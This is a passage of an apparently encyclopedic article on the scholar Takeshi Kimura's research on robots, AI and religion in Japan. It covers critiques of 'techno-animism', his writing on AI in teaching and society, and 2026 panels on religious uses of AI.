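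In *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), Makoto Kureha (2021), a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, criticises "techno-animism", the theory of Naho Kitano and others that Japanese people are at ease with robots because they see souls in them. Kureha finds some support for the claim about souls, since Japanese survey respondents are more willing than Europeans or Americans to grant that objects may have them. The claim that Japanese people are especially at ease with robots is much more doubtful. In a survey of seven countries, Americans had the most positive attitude to robots, and in another study Japanese and European students were about equally positive. When Japanese and American university teachers were compared, the Japanese expressed more favourable views in a questionnaire, but a test of automatic associations found no difference.

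The theory's supporters trace this friendliness to an ancient harmony with nature. Kureha replies that people in Japan cut down forests on a large scale long before industrialization, and that the government and villages later saved them for practical reasons, by limiting felling and planting trees. Kureha also warns that praise for a special Japanese bond with machines can hide real problems. In 2011, for instance, a Japanese city gave the seal robot PARO an entry in the family register, which foreign residents cannot have unless they become citizens.

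Kureha does not cite Kimura and mentions Mori only in passing, among roboticists who used animist imagery. Kimura had already distinguished Mori's position from explanations that appeal to Shinto or animism. An animist believes that a robot may have a soul, while Mori teaches that neither robots nor people have a fixed self. Kimura's account of Mori therefore does not depend on the theory Kureha rejects.

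Two of Kimura's wider remarks are easier to dispute. In 2015 he wrote that engineers who grew up in Japanese culture are unconsciously influenced by Japanese religion, and in the 2016 paper he suggested that few people in Japan criticised social robots because theirs is a culture of "form is emptiness", a phrase from Buddhist scripture. He offers no evidence that this teaching shapes public opinion, and an ordinary social cause could have the same effect. Kureha mentions, for example, that Japanese workers with lifetime employment had less reason to fear losing their jobs to the industrial robots of the 1980s. Kimura states a better principle in the same paper, that the link between a technology and a religion is never simply natural but is created by social conditions.

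### A human in the image of the robot

On 2 July 2015 Kimura gave a talk called "New Possibility or Fatal Demise: Human-in-Fusion-with-Robot" to the International Society for the Sociology of Religion at Louvain-la-Neuve in Belgium. An article on the same theme followed in the journal *Social Compass* in 2017. It very likely grew out of the talk, though KAKEN lists both only as results of Tanaka's grant.

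In *Robotics and AI in the sociology of religion*, Kimura (2017) asks what social and religious significance the new relationships between humans, robots and AI have. He draws on science and technology studies, the study of how societies and technologies shape each other. In the 2016 paper, which illustrates this approach, Kimura separates the viewpoints of the maker, the user and society at large. He adds that different kinds of robot create different relationships, and warns that a machine may acquire a meaning its designers never intended. Sociologists of religion can use the approach to study places with no church or creed, such as a hospital where a patient learns to walk in a robot suit.

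The article distinguishes three relationships. The physical one covers the robot suit, the robotic arm and the brain-machine interface, all familiar from Kimura's work around the Cybernics programme. Examples of the social relationship are PARO, which people stroke for comfort; Pepper; and OriHime, a small robot that lets someone who cannot leave home take part in events elsewhere. The psychological relationship is a conversation with an artificial "personality". Kimura's example, spelled "Bima48" in the abstract, is evidently Bina48, an American talking robot modelled on a living woman.

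The subtitle, "A human in imago roboticae", alludes to the biblical teaching that God made human beings in God's image, the *imago Dei*. Engineers often build robots in the image of humans, and Kimura's phrase reverses this. The abstract does not define the phrase, but the surrounding work suggests fairly clearly that it means people who live with robots, or join their bodies to them, begin to understand themselves by comparison with the machine. In 2016 Kimura had placed Mori close to the view that a robot is a mirror for human beings. He had also asked what people would become once they lived among robots instead of robots living among them.

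The examples support this idea to different degrees. A paralysed person who moves a robotic arm by thought has a direct reason to reconsider where the body ends. Someone who strokes PARO may learn that a machine can give comfort and still think of human beings as they did before. Bina48 appears to be the opposite case, a machine made in the image of a particular person. Interviews with users would be better evidence than the machines' design of whether people change their view of themselves.

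Kimura returned to the theme in a 2017 keynote at a conference in Indonesia. In the abstract of *Robot/AI Technology and Its Ethical and Religious Implications*, he writes that machines are fusing with human life in its bodily, social and intellectual dimensions, and that this is producing "new images of human". The intellectual dimension replaces the psychological one here, and he emphasizes how AI that communicates will affect humans as social beings. He does not say in this abstract or the one in *Social Compass* whether the fusion is a new possibility or a fatal demise, which is the question in the Louvain title. He comes closest to an answer in the 2016 paper, where the outcome depends on whether robots bring people together or isolate them.

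Moro cites both Mori articles in his essay on AI but uses neither the phrase *imago roboticae* nor the *Social Compass* article. Kimura moved on from Mori to religion and AI in general. In 2019 he gave a talk in Indonesia on "Artificial Intelligence and the Frontiers of Religiosity". That June, according to his University of Tsukuba profile, he published a 25-page introductory study of robots, AI and religion in a Japanese book on the religious history of mediating objects.

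## Writing and teaching on AI, 2020–2026

From 2020 Kimura wrote more about artificial intelligence than about robots, but the new work grew out of the old. In March 2020 he published a short piece on why it matters that a researcher of androids talks about religion. It seems to belong to a ten-page journal feature with Hiroshi Ishiguro, an engineer known for androids that closely resemble living people. That September Kimura gave a talk on emotion and AI as an "artificial other". The phrase recalls his first article on Masahiro Mori, *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism* (2015), where he described the robot as an "other" that confronts people.

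The University of Tsukuba profile, updated in August 2026, includes these written works on AI (translated titles are marked J):

| Date | Work | Published in |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | "Artificial Intelligence" | *The SAGE Encyclopedia of the Sociology of Religion* |
| March 2021 | "Imaginative representation and the technological present" (J) | 哲学・思想論集 |
| April 2021 | "Sexuality and Affection in the Time of Technological Innovation", with Beatriz Yumi Aoki | *Religions* |
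| June 2021 | "AI and Religion", special issue, as guest editor | *Religions* |
| December 2022 | "Rethinking human-centred AI in self-driving cars" (J) | 科学・技術研究 |
| June 2023 | "Does image generation by generative AI create a new aesthetic genre?" (J) | 総合人間学 |
| February 2025 | "Artistic Creativity in the Image AI Generator and Language as a Tool" | *Social and Ethical Consideration of AI in East Asia and Beyond* |
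| July 2025 | "Ethical and Social Concerns of Artificial Intelligence in Asia", with Levi Checketts and others | *Nanoethics* |
| September 2025 | "On the problems AI poses for the study of religion" (J) | 宗教研究 |
| February 2026 | "AI and the transformation of humanity" (J) | モラロジー研究 |
| June 2026 | "The expression of humanity in the age of AI" (J) | 中外日報 |

### Partners, cars and pictures

Kimura's 2017 article included conversation with an artificial "personality" among the relationships that sociologists of religion should study. His article with Aoki, on artificial partners in Japan, extends the subject to sex and affection.

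The subtitle of the 2022 article on self-driving cars is a question about whether developers prioritize technology that reduces accidents involving vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The main title refers to "human-centred AI", the principle that AI should serve human needs, but this principle doesn't specify which people a machine should serve first. For example, a car can be very safe for the passengers who paid for it and still endanger someone crossing the road.

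Kimura was then a member of a Tsukuba project on public acceptance of self-driving cars, led by Ayako Taniguchi. The project's keywords in KAKEN include self-driving buses, breaches of traffic rules, and experts and ordinary citizens. KAKEN apparently lists the talk on the artificial other, the article on artificial partners and the one on "imaginative representation" as outputs of this project, though none of their titles mentions cars. It does not list the 2022 article on cars.

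Kimura also spoke on the ethics of medical AI at a workshop with Taiwanese institutions in October 2022, and on medical AI, biosensors and privacy at a congress of applied mathematicians in August 2023.

Kimura's work on image generators began with a talk at a conference on AI in East Asia in March 2023. The Japanese article followed within three months. The English chapter appeared in 2025 in a book that probably came out of the conference, since their titles are so similar. The chapter's title connects artistic creativity with language as a tool. People direct an image generator by describing in words what they want, so someone who cannot draw can make a picture, but only as precisely as they can describe it. Kimura raised the same dependence on words when he discussed ChatGPT and students.

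### ChatGPT in the comparative religion class

In September 2022 Kimura gave a talk to the Japanese Association for Religious Studies (日本宗教学会) on "spirit tech", technology meant to bring about or deepen spiritual experience. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. In September 2023 Kimura spoke to the association again, on using AI in comparative religion classes. The abstract, in the association's *第82回学術大会 パネル発表要旨集* (2023), begins with the observation that ChatGPT had changed the relationship between religion and technology.

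Universities were then under pressure to digitise their teaching, and Kimura asks whether classes on religion should use generative AI at all. He points out that writing a good prompt takes knowledge and a wide vocabulary. He recommends teaching students to check the answers critically, because chatbots "hallucinate", or state false things as fact. Scholars know how to read an academic book critically, but Kimura asks what it would mean to read ChatGPT's answers that way, and on what basis anyone could rely on them.

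Prompts are a problem for teachers because students in an introductory course lack the knowledge to write good ones. The students who most need help are therefore the least able to ask for it well and the least likely to notice a mistake. A student who does not know that the Seneca and the Cayuga are separate nations will not object if a chatbot mixes them up. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but students then get less practice in catching them.

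The question about critical reading is harder. Kimura reads a written myth by asking who told it and to whom, but a chatbot's answer has no teller of that kind, and it depends partly on how the student worded the prompt. The student can check each fact against a book, but historians do more with a source than check its facts, and it is unclear how a student would do the rest with a chatbot's answer.

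Another speaker on the panel, Nobutaka Inoue of Kokugakuin University, had a similar worry about religion outside the classroom. He expected that people would sometimes be unable to tell who was behind a religious statement or piece of guidance. He also asked who gathers the data AI systems learn from, and how anyone could check the endless religious statements these systems can produce.

By August 2025 Kimura had begun to write about AI as a teacher, after earlier work on students' use of it. His paper at the world congress of historians of religions had a title beginning "When an AI agent teaches a course". An agent carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, so it could plan a course and mark essays as well as answer questions. The 24-page article on the problems AI poses for the study of religion appeared the next month, in one of the discipline's main Japanese journals.

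That September Kimura also gave a talk on AI and the "explanation and understanding" of religion, an old division in the field. Satoko Fujiwara, a scholar of religion at the University of Tokyo, had led a panel on it at the 2023 conference. According to the abstract printed by the 日本宗教学会, scholars in the tradition of Mircea Eliade try to understand religion without reducing it to something else, while cognitive and evolutionary scientists try to explain it by its causes. Fujiwara thinks people exaggerate the contrast, since Eliade's side also asked why religions exist and the scientists also need the believer's point of view. Chatbots can now write either kind of account on request, and if a fluent interpretation is no longer evidence of a scholar's understanding, it becomes more pressing to say what that understanding consists of.

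### Humanity, politics and the self

In June 2025 Kimura spoke to a moral science group at Reitaku University about technological innovation and the transformation of humanity. The February 2026 article has nearly the same title and very likely developed from the talk. *Ningensei*, translated here as "humanity", can mean human nature or humane qualities such as kindness, so the title covers changes both in what people are and in how they behave.

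The same word appears in Kimura's article of 19 June 2026, the fifth in a series on religion and AI in the *Chugai Nippo*, a newspaper about religion and culture. In March, apparently in the same series, the paper published an essay by Takahiko Kameyama on "Buddhabot", an AI system that gives advice based on Buddhist scriptures. Kameyama discusses Buddhabot as an intermediary between Buddhist knowledge and the people who practise Buddhism, according to a notice from a Kyoto University institute, IFOHS's *New Essay by Associate Professor Kameyama on “Buddhabot” Published in Chugai Nippo* (2026). Kimura's title is broader and concerns how humanity shows itself in the age of AI.

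Kimura turned to politics in a talk on AI and the crisis of "techno-fascism" on 13 December 2025, at a public symposium at Waseda University in Tokyo on religion, thought and culture in an AI society. The president of Doshisha University spoke there about conspiracy theories that AI speeds up, from a Christian perspective, according to the university's *An article on the public symposium held at Waseda University* (2026). In *Technofascism*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2026) uses the term for forms of control, organisation and ideology that have come with digital technology and strikingly resemble historical fascism. He published this after Kimura's talk, and Kimura may have used the word differently.

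Fujiwara describes a related danger in *AI時代の宗教と宗教学* ("Religion and the study of religion in the age of AI"), slides for a symposium of the Science Council of Japan. She imagines a society in which AI is wiser than people and always offers each of them the best choice. Harm from cults would disappear, but people would live under a new totalitarianism, merely believing that they were living as they liked. Some would demand the freedom to fail, and some might withdraw to self-sufficient communes.

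The dangers Kimura names in these titles are social and political: road accidents, the loss of privacy, and techno-fascism. None mentions human extinction or an AI that escapes human control. The titles show which dangers he chose to discuss, but not how serious he thinks they are or what he would do about them.

Kimura has also worked on the boundary of the self. He wrote on brain-machine interfaces during the Cybernics years, and he is a member of a 2024–2026 project at Tsukuba, led by Koji Ota, on technologies that merge people's thoughts. Its Japanese title includes a phrase that means roughly "the melting of the subject". KAKEN lists brain-to-brain interfaces, which would pass signals from one person's brain to another's, among the project's keywords. If two people reached a decision through linked brains, it could be hard to say whose decision it was and which of them should answer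 for it.

In February 2026 Kimura spoke about focused ultrasound at a meeting of a research area called "Dystopian Ethics", to which the project apparently belongs. Researchers can aim focused ultrasound through the skull to change activity in a small part of the brain without surgery. In the title Kimura asks what a religious experience is when technology awakens it. This question goes back to the 2022 talk on spirit tech. It is awkward for the study of religion because a technician decides when the experience starts, whereas believers often take such an experience to come from beyond themselves.

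### Work with religious organisations

Since October 2021 Kimura has belonged to a group on AI in Asia under the Pontifical Council for Culture, a Vatican department that Pope Francis merged into a larger one in 2022. His University of Tsukuba profile still lists the role as current. He took part in the G20 Interfaith Forum earlier in 2021, and in November of that year he lectured at the University of Siena on religion, social robots and AI. In October 2025 he spoke on humanoid robots and human development at a Christian Conference of Asia consultation on AI and posthumanism.

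Kimura also speaks to local audiences. In August 2026 he gave a talk on AI and creativity at a citizens' university in Tsukuba.

Kimura organised a panel on the use of AI in religious practice for 12 September 2026, at the 85th conference of the Japanese Association for Religious Studies (日本宗教学会). According to the programme, *第85回学術大会 パネル発表要旨集* (2026), the panel's premise is that religious uses of AI raise problems that do not arise elsewhere in society, and that these problems differ between religions. AI had become a common subject by then, and another panel on religious culture and AI was scheduled for the next day.

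Four speakers were to present cases. Daisuke Inoue had used interviews and questionnaires to study an AI system that the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai promotes to its members. He asked whether it affects things like their trust in leaders and how they pass on their faith. Hiroyuki Kurosaki was to discuss Shinto shrines, where few people had yet used generative AI. Norichika Horie was surveying spiritual practitioners, mainly fortune-tellers, and suspected that they variously treat AI as a tool, a conversation partner, a spirit guide or even a transcendent being.

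Yuki Shiozaki discussed the fatwa, an Islamic scholar's answer to a question of doctrine. Shiozaki reports that almost all Islamic scholars accept AI as a useful tool but refuse to give it full responsibility for the answer. A valid answer requires mastery of the Quran, the reported sayings of Muhammad and the classical texts, and an understanding of the society the question comes from.

Kimura planned to ask the speakers which features of each religion affect "AIの価値判断". The Japanese phrase can mean either how people judge AI or what value judgements an AI makes, though the first reading fits the four cases better.

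### Fujiwara's warning

Fujiwara criticises what she calls "reduction to religion", the habit of tracing attitudes to AI back to a religious tradition. One example is the claim that the idea of the singularity, a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and develops beyond human control, comes from Christianity. The imagined machine's resemblance to an all-knowing, all-powerful God does not prove that origin. Christianity also supplies the opposite view, that a machine can never have a soul unless God gives it one.

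Her other example is the appeal to Japanese animism, which Kureha also criticises. Fujiwara once gave a paper in Europe on Mindar, an android in the form of Kannon, the Buddhist figure of compassion. A European in the audience found Mindar merely frightening and concluded that Japan must be an animist country if people there could worship it. Fujiwara suspects that people too readily use religion to explain what seems strange to them.

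Moro, who criticised Mori's Buddhism, argues that the Buddhist idea that plants attain Buddhahood became "native Japanese culture" only through later interpretation, and calls the result an invented tradition. An explanation that traces the attitude to this tradition may therefore be wrong about the tradition's age as well as its influence.

Kimura's remarks in 2015 and 2016 about the influence of Japanese religion on engineers and public opinion are open to this criticism, because they rely only on resemblance. His explanation of American military robots has a similar weakness, although it appeals to a history of violence rather than religion.

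The warning applies less to his interpretation of Mori, because Mori himself explained robots through Buddhism. It does not apply to the 2023 abstract, which contains no claim about where attitudes to AI come from.

The 2026 panel's question comes closer, because it assumes that features of a religion affect how people judge AI. This is reasonable for fatwas, where the scholars explicitly give doctrinal grounds for refusing to hand over responsibility. Shinto is less straightforward. Kurosaki reports that from the late 1990s some people urged shrines to use the internet cautiously, to protect the dignity of the faith. From the 2010s, disasters, the pandemic and a falling population pushed shrines towards information technology for outreach and fundraising. A comparison of doctrines alone would miss those pressures. It might also attribute to Soka Gakkai's teachings what the movement's size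 and central organisation explain better.

Fujiwara wants philosophical reflection on AI to be combined with surveys of what people think and feel about it. She considers it fruitless to argue over whether an AI can have a mind, and would rather find out when people believe it has one and whether this belief correlates with being religious. Horie's survey is close to what she recommends, since it compares fortune-tellers, clergy and people who are merely interested in spirituality. If these groups regard the same chatbot differently, that will be some evidence relevant to Kimura's question. Otherwise, habits of use may matter more than belief.
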